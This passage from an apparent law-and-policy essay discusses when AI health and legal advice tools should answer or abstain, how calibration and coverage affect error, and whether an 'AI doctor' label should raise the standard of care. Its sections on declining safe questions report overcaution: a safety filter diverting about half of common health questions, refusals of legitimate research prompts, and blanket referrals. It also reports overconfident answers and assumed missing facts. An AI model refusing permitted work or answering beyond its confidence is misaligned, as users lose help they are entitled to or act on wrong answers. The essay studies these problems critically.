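p > (c − a) / (1 + c)

Suppose that for a general assistant c is 9 and a is 1, because most users can easily look elsewhere. The threshold is then 80%. The company then sells the same model as an "AI doctor", and more people act on its answers without checking them, so c rises to 19. If nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 90%. But the name also attracts people who have no doctor or have decided not to see one. If this raises a to 5, the threshold falls to 70%. A professional label can therefore make errors more harmful and still lower the threshold for answering.

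A seller could misuse this result to defend a careless product. With c at 19, an answer that has a 70% chance of being right scores −5 on average, the same as silence. The threshold is lower only because the user has no better option, and the seller can often provide one. If the app could connect users to a pharmacist immediately, a would fall to almost zero and the threshold would rise to about 95%. A court should be sceptical of a seller who points to its users' lack of alternatives, especially if its own advertising persuaded them not to see a doctor.

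The harm done by declining to answer also depends on the question. The man with the sore back can phone a pharmacist or put up with the pain for an evening, so the threshold for answering him should be close to 95% even under label C, the "AI doctor". Someone having a severe asthma attack could die while looking for help elsewhere. The model should send that person to hospital even if it is far from certain, because an unnecessary trip does much less harm than a missed emergency.

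### What the rule needs

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose c is 9 and the model reports 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. Its answers score −1.5 on average, so silence would be better for users even if it scored −1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong.

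*Large language models in healthcare*, a review of published studies, found that only a minority reported calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and that models were often overconfident in wrong answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* let models answer "I don't know". Across medical disciplines, it found no significant link between how accurate a model was and how often it abstained, so users could not count on a model to decline more often in its weaker subjects.

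Telling a model the threshold is not enough either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper from Kalai's team, stated the scoring rule to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked them 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of three or nine points for an error, each model would have scored higher by declining every question.

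Small models may barely respond to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were reacting to the format of the instruction rather than to the stakes. A seller therefore cannot prove that its product weighs risks just by showing that it often declines to answer.

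A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the probabilities using questions with known answers, and let through only the answers above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this scored better than the "I abstain" line. But at 75%, it scored worse than that line when the adjustment came from a different set of questions. A company that calibrates its "AI doctor" on exam questions should therefore recheck the calibration on questions from patients.

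Somebody also has to decide how heavily to penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the product and its users. *Commit or Abstain?* has no measured estimate of how much worse a wrong legal citation is than an unnecessary check, so it tries ratios of 1, 5 and 10. A company that chooses c alone has a commercial reason to set it low, since an app that often declines will lose customers. Doctors and patients would be better judges of how much harm a missed drug interaction does.

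A single value of c also cannot cover every error. Suppose that in 1,000 answers, product X makes 50 minor errors and one severe error, while product Y makes 20 minor errors and five severe ones. If a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a severe one does 500, Y does 2,520 units of harm and X does 550, even though Y has about half the error rate. A seller should therefore count severe errors separately and set their own limit for them.

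The threshold can also differ between answers to the same question. Wrongly telling a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe can put him in hospital, while wrongly telling someone else to avoid it leaves them with a weaker painkiller for an evening. If c is 99 for a wrong "yes" and 1 for a wrong "no", the model needs 99% confidence to say yes but only 50% to say no. The value of c for a wrong "no" should still be above zero, because false alarms also do harm.

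### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of questions that a product answers. A seller can nearly always reduce the error rate among those answers by having the product answer fewer questions.

| Product | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Answers the easier half | 490 | 10 | 500 | 50% | 2% |

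The cautious product could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, and its rival could truthfully advertise nearly twice as many right answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points (c = 9) and an unanswered question loses none, the cautious product scores 400 and the rival scores zero. If each unanswered question loses one point, the cautious product's score falls to −100 and the rival ranks first. The ranking changes because the rival gets 82% of the harder questions right, which is below the 90% threshold for answering in the first case but above the 80% threshold in the second.

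Kalai's team had GPT-5 answer each question twice and kept the answer only if the two versions agreed. The scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* imply that this cut the share of questions answered from 93% to 56%, and the error rate among those answers from about 47% to 25%. The share of all questions answered correctly also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a company that ranked its models by that share alone would have rejected the safer version.

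A buyer learns little from a measured accuracy claim unless the seller reports both the error rate and the share of questions answered, for the same set of questions. For example, Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate did not show how few questions the tool answered.

### Answering without enough to go on

A legal research tool may fail to find the right authority. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this situation with 5,314 questions from CaseHOLD, a dataset in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses which of five holdings the cited case stands for. The study added "none of these" as an option and, in 1,670 questions, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

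Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, did so in 30% to 61%. Jev, the most cautious of these, also declined 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, while every text-generating model declined less than 8%.

Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the text-generating models, Jev picked about 130 fewer wrong holdings in the altered questions but declined at least 660 more of the answerable ones. On these two counts alone, Jev is the better choice only if a wrong citation does more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary search. That ratio would change in practice, because the researcher chose how many questions had no right answer. A tool could also use both kinds of model. Accepting Gemini's answer only when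 a decision model agreed halved Gemini's wrong citations, and the other questions went to a person for review.

People without lawyers may not know which facts to give a model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which, when requests were incomplete, models assumed the missing facts and answered 41.1% of the time. It also reports the *AbstentionBench* (2025) finding that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Such training raises scores on many tests, so a developer could release a model that is more accurate but less likely to decline when it should.

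Developers can train models to do better. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. It used 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and removed the passage containing the answer from half of the versions. In those versions, the reward model should give a higher score to a reply saying that the evidence is insufficient. Most ordinary reward models were only slightly better than chance at judging answers on a similar general test. Further training on suitable examples improved performance by up to 25.6 percentage points.

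### Declining questions that are safe to answer

Models also decline questions that they could safely answer, at measured rates that vary widely. *HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals to open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall but 2% of those in Zulu, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter sent requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to an older model. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on 500 questions that people commonly search for online. The filter sent 48.6% of them to the older model, including "Can a heart failure be cured?" Another 21 answers stopped partway through. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested for comparison, declined 19% of the same questions.

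The filter passed questions to an older model rather than refusing them, and the researchers did not record whether that model answered. Because the filter was meant to prevent misuse, Anthropic had deliberately set it to catch some harmless requests. But it did not account for how much a wrong answer could hurt the person asking. It caught only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment, where errors may be most dangerous, but 27 of the 30 questions that contained the word "cancer".

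Filters affect researchers too. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that three models refused more than half of a set of biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused these harmless prompts slightly more often than borderline ones.

Even stating a professional purpose can increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models with harmless requests on subjects that come up in criminal law, such as violence. Three of the models refused significantly more often when the request began by saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Llama 3.1 refused 19% of requests that used paragraphs from real Swiss judgments, and 40% when the supreme court introduction was added. A firm that builds a legal tool on a small model should therefore test whether telling the model about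 its users makes it refuse more of their legitimate requests.

Models usually answer medical questions and add a referral instead of refusing. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Sharma and colleagues measured a sharp fall in disclaimers, but they did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the two findings are compatible.

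The models in the study by Reis and colleagues used more urgent language for more urgent cases. But three of the four told most people with minor complaints to see a doctor, although the researchers thought online advice was enough at first. If almost every answer includes a referral, the man on warfarin cannot tell from a referral whether his question is unusually risky.

### What developers say about professional advice

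Developers' own rules treat advice in licensed fields as a special case. In October 2025, OpenAI's policies prohibited using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. After rumours spread that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that nothing had changed. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's medical AI work, said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but could still help people understand medical and legal topics.

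The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 is aimed instead at customers who provide AI tools to others. It forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials, or automate high-stakes medical or legal actions without human review. The man who asks ChatGPT about his own tablets does not break these rules, but a small firm that sells OpenAI's model as an "AI doctor" with no doctor involved probably does.

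These policies govern what customers do with the model, while a separate OpenAI document, the Model Spec, sets out how the model itself should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among its rules "Provide information without giving regulated advice". This applies at the developer level, so a company building on the model can change the rule but an ordinary user cannot. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also promises ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information".

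The two aims can conflict, but they don't have to in the warfarin case. A model can give the man what he needs without prescribing anything, by explaining that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. Both aims are harder to satisfy when someone asks how to reduce a dose of epilepsy medicine, because any useful answer is close to a prescription.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about professional advice as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer it quotes, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer. But an injured person could also use such a policy against the company that wrote it, because a company that requires its customers to involve a professional in medical advice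 can hardly claim it did not foresee the danger of leaving one out.

### Refusing, referring, asking and hedging

When a model has low confidence in its answer, it has several options, and some leave the user much worse off than others. Refusing leaves the user without an answer, so it makes sense only when any answer would be dangerous or the subject is outside what the product can do. A refusal should still include a reason. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes between a topic missing from its documents and a gap that the user could not fill by giving more details, so that the user knows whether to try another source.

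A referral makes declining to answer less harmful if the user can reach the person the model names. Like a warning, it needs to be specific.

**Asking for a missing fact** is often the best choice because it can make a safe answer possible. Suppose one in 50 people who ask whether they can take ibuprofen is on a blood thinner. A model that answers yes without asking about other medicines is right at most 98% of the time, which is too low if the threshold is 99%. Asking takes a few seconds and removes most of the doubt. The models in the painkiller study often failed to detect when a question was needed, so a seller may have to build this step into the product.

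**Stating uncertainty in an answer** helps only people who can use it. Someone who reads that ibuprofen is "probably fine" may simply take it. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* found that models often declined to put a number on the words doctors use for risk, more often when the patient sounded anxious or the condition was severe. The numbers they did give were closer to the public's understanding of those words than to clinical guidelines, which could mislead patients about their risk.

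Under label A, the general assistant should ask about other medicines before it says any drug is safe. Otherwise, it should give general information and name someone to contact. It has no reason to refuse all health questions. Its maker hasn't promised medical skill, but many users will act on its answers anyway.

Label B calls for stating uncertainty more than the other labels do, because a doctor can interpret "two sources disagree." Declining to answer does little harm, since the doctor can look up the interaction elsewhere. A vague referral to a doctor is useless because the user is already a doctor. The tool should also point out gaps in the record, such as a missing list of current medicines, since a busy doctor may not notice them.

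The company behind label C has invited people to ask its product what they would ask a doctor, so it should build the product to ask the questions a doctor would ask. The product should answer when it has enough facts, and otherwise hand over to a human and say clearly how urgent the problem is. A flat refusal is hardest to justify here, because the company's advertising attracted the question. If the man says he takes warfarin, the model should plainly answer no. Telling him only to see a doctor would also fail him.

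## Whether the claim should set the standard

Calling a product an "AI doctor" becomes expensive if the company then has to build one that asks the questions a doctor would ask. Several bodies of law already attach some consequences to such a name. The argument for letting the claim set the standard of care has four steps.

A professional label should raise the standard of care because it leads people to rely on a product more and check it less. It also attracts people with more at stake, such as someone who has symptoms and no doctor. The seller chooses the label, profits from it and can test whether it is accurate. Anyone who seeks to profit by inviting others to rely on them should answer for the results.

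Experiments can show how people respond to a label, but the principle about inviting reliance is a moral one and needs a different kind of defence.

### Whether people trust an "AI nurse" more

The closest test is *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026). In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 American adults three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice, including whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort. They told each participant that the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which they described as not built for clinical use.

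For the questions about chest discomfort and diet, participants rated the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The gap between the two AI sources was not statistically significant. Participants were also about equally willing to say the patient should follow the AI nurse's advice (3.20 out of 4) and ChatGPT's (3.22). The study's standard errors imply that the specialist label changed the credibility score by −0.22 to +0.06 points, so any average gain was tiny. The researchers excluded anyone who could not say where the advice came from, so inattention does not explain the result.

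However, the experiment compared an unfamiliar product with a famous one. People may have trusted ChatGPT because they knew it, so a cleaner test would give one unknown product two names. Participants also judged advice given to someone else, and none of it was clearly wrong.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that fitted common sense scored 0.34 points higher than accurate advice that did not. This is a problem for the man on warfarin, because "yes, you can take an ordinary painkiller" sounds like common sense whatever the label.

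Other experiments compare "AI" with "human" or "doctor", which shows whether people respond to labels at all but not whether they trust an "AI doctor" more than an "AI assistant". Medical Xpress (2024) describes one in which more than 2,000 people read identical medical advice that they believed came from a doctor, a chatbot, or a doctor using AI. According to Landrum and colleagues, the participants were suspicious of AI involvement. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied the real author and the stated author separately. Text labelled as human scored 3.80 for trust, and text labelled as AI scored 3.67. The real author made a bigger difference, with text from a language model scoring 3.85 and text by humans 3.62.

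*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested whether a label makes people accept bad answers. Four doctors sorted answers from GPT-3, a very old model, into more and less accurate ones. When 96 members of the public rated these answers and others written by doctors, without knowing the source, they judged 87% of the less accurate GPT-3 answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about equally willing to follow either.

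In a separate experiment with 100 people, the researchers labelled every answer as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label increased trust in the accurate AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in the inaccurate ones (p = 0.49). With only about 33 people per label, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The clearer danger is that people trusted poor answers even without a label.

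Some evidence suggests that specialist labels affect how much people trust an AI system. Parents and young patients in *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot* expected a chatbot built for their condition to be more reliable than ChatGPT, though nobody had built it yet. Kollerup and colleagues, cited in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025), changed the description of an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity, and people's trust shifted even though the medical information stayed the same.

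Wadhwa and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India four versions of a chatbot with identical health content. The workers' favorite version told stories about their peers, and they often trusted it when it was wrong. Their least favorite spoke for the health department, but it made them pause and cross-check. An official voice can therefore make people more careful. An "AI doctor" app with a warm, chatty manner might make them less careful, but that would be due more to its manner than to its name.

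### Trust, checking and reliance

Most of these studies measured trust, but the argument is about what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research and distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly. The researchers concluded that nobody has yet established whether an organisation's backing makes people scrutinise a chatbot less.

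How much people trust a source can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because AI was socially easier to ask. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer. A label that raised trust could therefore do harm, but there is only weak evidence that labels such as "AI doctor" raise trust.

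The worked example of the Hand formula assumed that the name "AI doctor" makes users ten times as likely to act on a wrong answer without checking it. None of these experiments supports so large an increase. An injured person who wanted to use the formula this way would need evidence about the particular product.

The seller could easily collect that evidence by randomly assigning users to see the same app under one of two names and recording how many open a source before they leave. If 20% do so under the plain name, a test with about 900 users per name would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 15% under the other. A seller that already tests which name attracts more subscribers would have little reason to object to also testing which name makes them less careful.

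### Doctors and wrong advice

Under label B, the clinicians' tool, the seller expects a trained reader to catch errors. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which novices tended to follow poor advice and experts to ignore good advice. That pattern supports a higher standard for label C than for label B.

Experiments with doctors are less reassuring. In *Do as AI say*, doctors read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice lower, yet wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse under either label. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment, used only correct advice, and doctors rated the "AI" advice higher than the "human" advice.

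*Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave those patients more doses, regardless of how reliable they thought the system was. So the company behind the clinicians' tool cannot assume that sceptical doctors will protect patients from the tool's mistakes.

According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer. Advertising that a model "cites its sources" may therefore affect a doctor's behaviour more than advertising that it is "for clinicians", which is a reason to hold the seller to a strict standard of accuracy for its citations.

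### Who responds to the label

Limited evidence suggests that a medical label appeals to people with more at stake. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism by asking, for example, whether participants thought they understood their health better than most doctors do. More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not ChatGPT. Earlier research links such scepticism to having no regular doctor and delaying visits.

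The correlation explains only about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the analysis was exploratory. The researchers also assigned the sources, so no participant had chosen the AI nurse. But a label can leave average trust unchanged and still appeal to the people least likely to get a second opinion.

A product's name can raise the standard of care by attracting users who stand to lose more, even if it makes nobody more trusting. Suppose the name "AI doctor" attracts sicker users, so that the average loss in the Hand example is $25,000 instead of $5,000. If they act on errors no more often than the general assistant's users do, the expected loss rises from $500,000 to $2,500,000. That exceeds the precaution's $2,000,000 cost, so the company has a duty to take it. A seller's records could show whether its users are sicker, which would be better evidence than a survey about trust.

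### Why an invitation creates a duty

If labels hardly change behaviour, someone could object that the seller has caused no extra danger and so should not owe extra care. This objection is persuasive if the standard exists only to prevent accidents cheaply, but less so if it also reflects what the seller has offered to do.

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient owes a surgeon's skill because she has taken on a surgeon's work, even though the patient has not relied on anything she said. A company that offers to do a doctor's work for the public has likewise asked people to treat its product as capable of that work. Once someone is hurt, the company should not be allowed to argue that sensible people never believed its claim.

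The comparison is limited because a surgeon controls the patient's body, while the man with the sore back can close the app and phone a pharmacist. The company also sold him software, perhaps for a few dollars a month. But it chose how to advertise that software, and could have sold it as a source of general information. The company's control over its claim is the strongest part of the argument, because a seller who cannot meet a doctor's standard can easily avoid owing it by claiming less.

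### Whether careful developers would stay away

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a similar rule for AI agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law on people who act for others, requires agents to show the care that is normal in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills. Kolt infers that an AI agent "developed or adapted for a specific domain" should meet a higher standard there than a general-purpose agent. He credits nobody else with this rule, and he also raises his own objection to it.

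Kolt finds the rule reasonable at first glance but worries about its effect on incentives. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might decide not to build specialised agents to avoid the higher standard. Companies with fewer resources might build them instead, and make them less reliable and less safe.

His version of the rule depends on how a company built its product, so it would apply to a developer that trained a model for medicine and never advertised it. Under a rule based on claims, the same developer could improve its model's medical answers without facing the higher standard, unless it sold the model as a doctor. That reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a developer that never sells a medical product has less reason to pay for medical safeguards.

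How much liability discourages a developer from launching a medical version of its assistant depends on what the developer would owe without one. Suppose the medical version would add $5 million a year to profits before liability, and the developer would then expect to pay a total of $6 million a year for injuries. If it owes nothing for drug questions put to its general assistant, launching the medical version would lose it $1 million a year, so it won't launch. If it already expects to pay $4 million a year for those questions, the medical version adds only $2 million in liability and is worth launching. A minimum duty for general assistants therefore weakens Kolt's objection.

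Dickinson worries about almost the opposite outcome. He argues that rules written for particular technologies protect the large incumbents that help shape them, and that they push new products out of contested fields into ones where the law is more tolerant. He prefers general common law. His argument weighs against a detailed "AI doctor" statute, but not against the old rule that people who claim a skill must exercise it.

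Since Kolt's article, OpenAI has launched products for patients and for clinicians. No court has clearly imposed the higher standard on such a product, so these launches do not prove him wrong.

### Sellers who say nothing

A rule based only on claims would let a company escape the standard by making no claims. People already use general assistants for medical questions, even when a dedicated health chatbot is available. In *AI chatbots for health information-seeking and self-diagnosis among Saudi university students*, 74.1% of 511 students used AI chatbots for health. ChatGPT was the most used, although 40.7% of the students used Sehhaty AI, an official Saudi health chatbot.

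The "AI nurse" experiment strengthens this objection. If people find ChatGPT as credible as a specialist product, they will rely on it just as much, even though its maker hasn't made the claim. The man on warfarin would be in as much danger under label A as under C, but the law would protect him only under C.

This is a decisive objection to making the claim the only source of duty, but not to giving the claim some weight. A company can owe basic care because it knows how people use its assistant, and more care if it also offers the assistant as a doctor. Gennari and Palmieri's functional test and the European Commission's treatment of broadly presented systems respond to the same gap in regulation.

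### Capability instead of marketing

Another objection is that the standard should depend on what a product can do rather than how it is advertised. Marketing departments choose names, and a specialised name is weak evidence of accuracy. Kolt's own reason for a higher standard is that we should expect more from an agent that is more capable in a field.

Suppose two companies each advertise a model as an "AI doctor," but one model can catch 95% of dangerous drug combinations and the other only 70%. If each company is held only to what its own model can do, the first could breach its standard if its model caught 90%, while the second would meet its standard if its model caught 70%. The second company would have a reason not to improve its model, and patients who bought it would be entitled to less protection even though both products were advertised the same way.

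Capability is still useful evidence of which precautions a company could have taken. If a model reliably spots the ibuprofen problem when prompted to check its own answer, its maker will struggle to explain why the product doesn't include that check. Courts can consider this evidence without lowering the standard for weak models.

### People who never saw the claim

The person injured by a model's error may never have seen the product's name. An "AI doctor" might give a mother a wrong answer about her child's medicine, or it might wrongly tell a driver that a new tablet doesn't cause drowsiness, and the driver then hits a pedestrian. Neither the child nor the pedestrian relied on the product's name or its answers.

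In both cases, someone else relied on the product and passed on the danger, so the claim can still explain the injury. The same is true for patients whose doctor uses the clinicians' tool. It would be strange for the company to owe a duty of care over the child's dose to the mother but not to the child.

Sometimes the person who acts on an answer doesn't know how the model was advertised. A man might copy an answer from an "AI doctor" into a family group chat without saying where it came from, and his aunt might act on it. She didn't rely on the name, but a duty based on foreseeable use would still protect her, because people often forward medical advice to relatives.

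### People with no professional to ask

A strict duty could also make products more expensive or less likely to answer. This would hurt people who cannot afford a doctor, for whom a fairly good answer may be much better than none.

Suppose that for every 10,000 users, an "AI doctor" prevents 30 serious injuries and causes five, a net benefit of 25. A stricter standard makes the company add a safeguard that reduces the injuries it causes to two, so the net benefit rises to 28. But the safeguard also raises the price and drives some users away, and they get no other help. If a share q of users leaves, the stricter standard is worthwhile only if

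28(1 − q) > 25, or q < 3/28 ≈ 0.11

The stricter standard does more harm than good if it drives away more than about 11% of users. A court or legislature should therefore consider a safeguard's cost and which users would leave because of it. Hardly anyone would leave over a quick question about other medicines, but a great many might if review by a doctor were compulsory.

The objection does not justify a lower standard for everyone who lacks a doctor. These users are the least able to get a second opinion, so an error may hurt them more. A company that wants to serve them cheaply can offer a more modest product, which would be held to a lower standard than an "AI doctor" but would still have to handle common drug questions sensibly.

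### Four possible rules

The choice is then between four rules. The standard of care could depend only on the claim, only on foreseeable use, or only on capability. Or foreseeable use could set a minimum standard, which claims can raise but disclaimers cannot lower.

Some invented figures make the rules easier to compare. Suppose ordinary precautions would keep a general assistant's dangerous answers to people on blood thinners below one in 200, while doctors give such answers one time in 1,000. With every available safeguard, this company's model could reach one in 2,000. Doctors who use the clinicians' tool catch half its errors, so it can make twice as many errors as a model without that check and expose patients to the same risk. Each rule would imply roughly the corresponding limit, though a court would usually examine precautions rather than the error rate alone.

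| Rule | A: general assistant | B: clinicians' tool | C: "AI doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | No limit | Accurate citations only | 1 in 1,000 |
| Foreseeable use alone | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Capability alone | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Floor that claims can raise | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100, and accurate citations | 1 in 1,000 |

If the **claim alone** sets the standard, sellers have a good reason to test a product before they advertise it as a doctor. The rule is also easy to apply because anyone can read an advertisement. But it rewards modest advertising, since a popular general assistant could give dangerous answers to one in 50 people on blood thinners without breaching it.

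A standard based on **foreseeable use alone** rewards companies that study what people actually ask. It protects users of all three products, including those who never saw a claim. However, if the same people ask the same questions under labels A and C, the sellers of both products owe the same care, so a seller can call its assistant a doctor without owing any more. The limit for label C would be stricter if the name attracted sicker users, but the injured person would have to prove that it did. A company could also reduce its duties by blocking health questions, which would leave some people without any help.

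A standard based on capability alone treats identical models the same way, which is attractive when only their labels differ. It also requires the most from the companies best able to prevent harm. But it rewards a company for staying ignorant of what its model could do, and in this example it would require every expensive safeguard on a general assistant, however much they burdened its users.

The evidence best supports a minimum standard of care for all models, which a seller's claims can raise. This approach does not require proof that a label makes people careless, because the minimum protects everyone and the higher standard depends on what the seller offers and to whom. A model that gives dangerous answers one time in 500 would be acceptable as a general assistant but not as an "AI doctor". A seller who wanted the commercial benefit of calling it an "AI doctor" would have to improve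 the model first.

Research on warnings supports the part of this rule that limits disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues report that a general notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 people, who read 15 short exchanges with a health chatbot. Between 11% and 36% of them accepted each of the five wrong answers as accurate, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The survey is weak evidence on its own because it did not vary disclaimers independently of the other features, and no clinician checked which answers were wrong.

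More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them catch its errors. A limit that changes what people do, such as handing drug questions to a pharmacist, should therefore help a company meet the floor, but a general disclaimer should not.

Courts would still have to set the floor, which would be difficult. If they set it close to what a doctor would do, the label would make almost no difference, and small developers might block health questions altogether. If they set it too low, sellers could again escape most of their duties by staying silent. The floor would also have to rise as safeguards become cheaper, so meeting it at launch would not protect a company for long.
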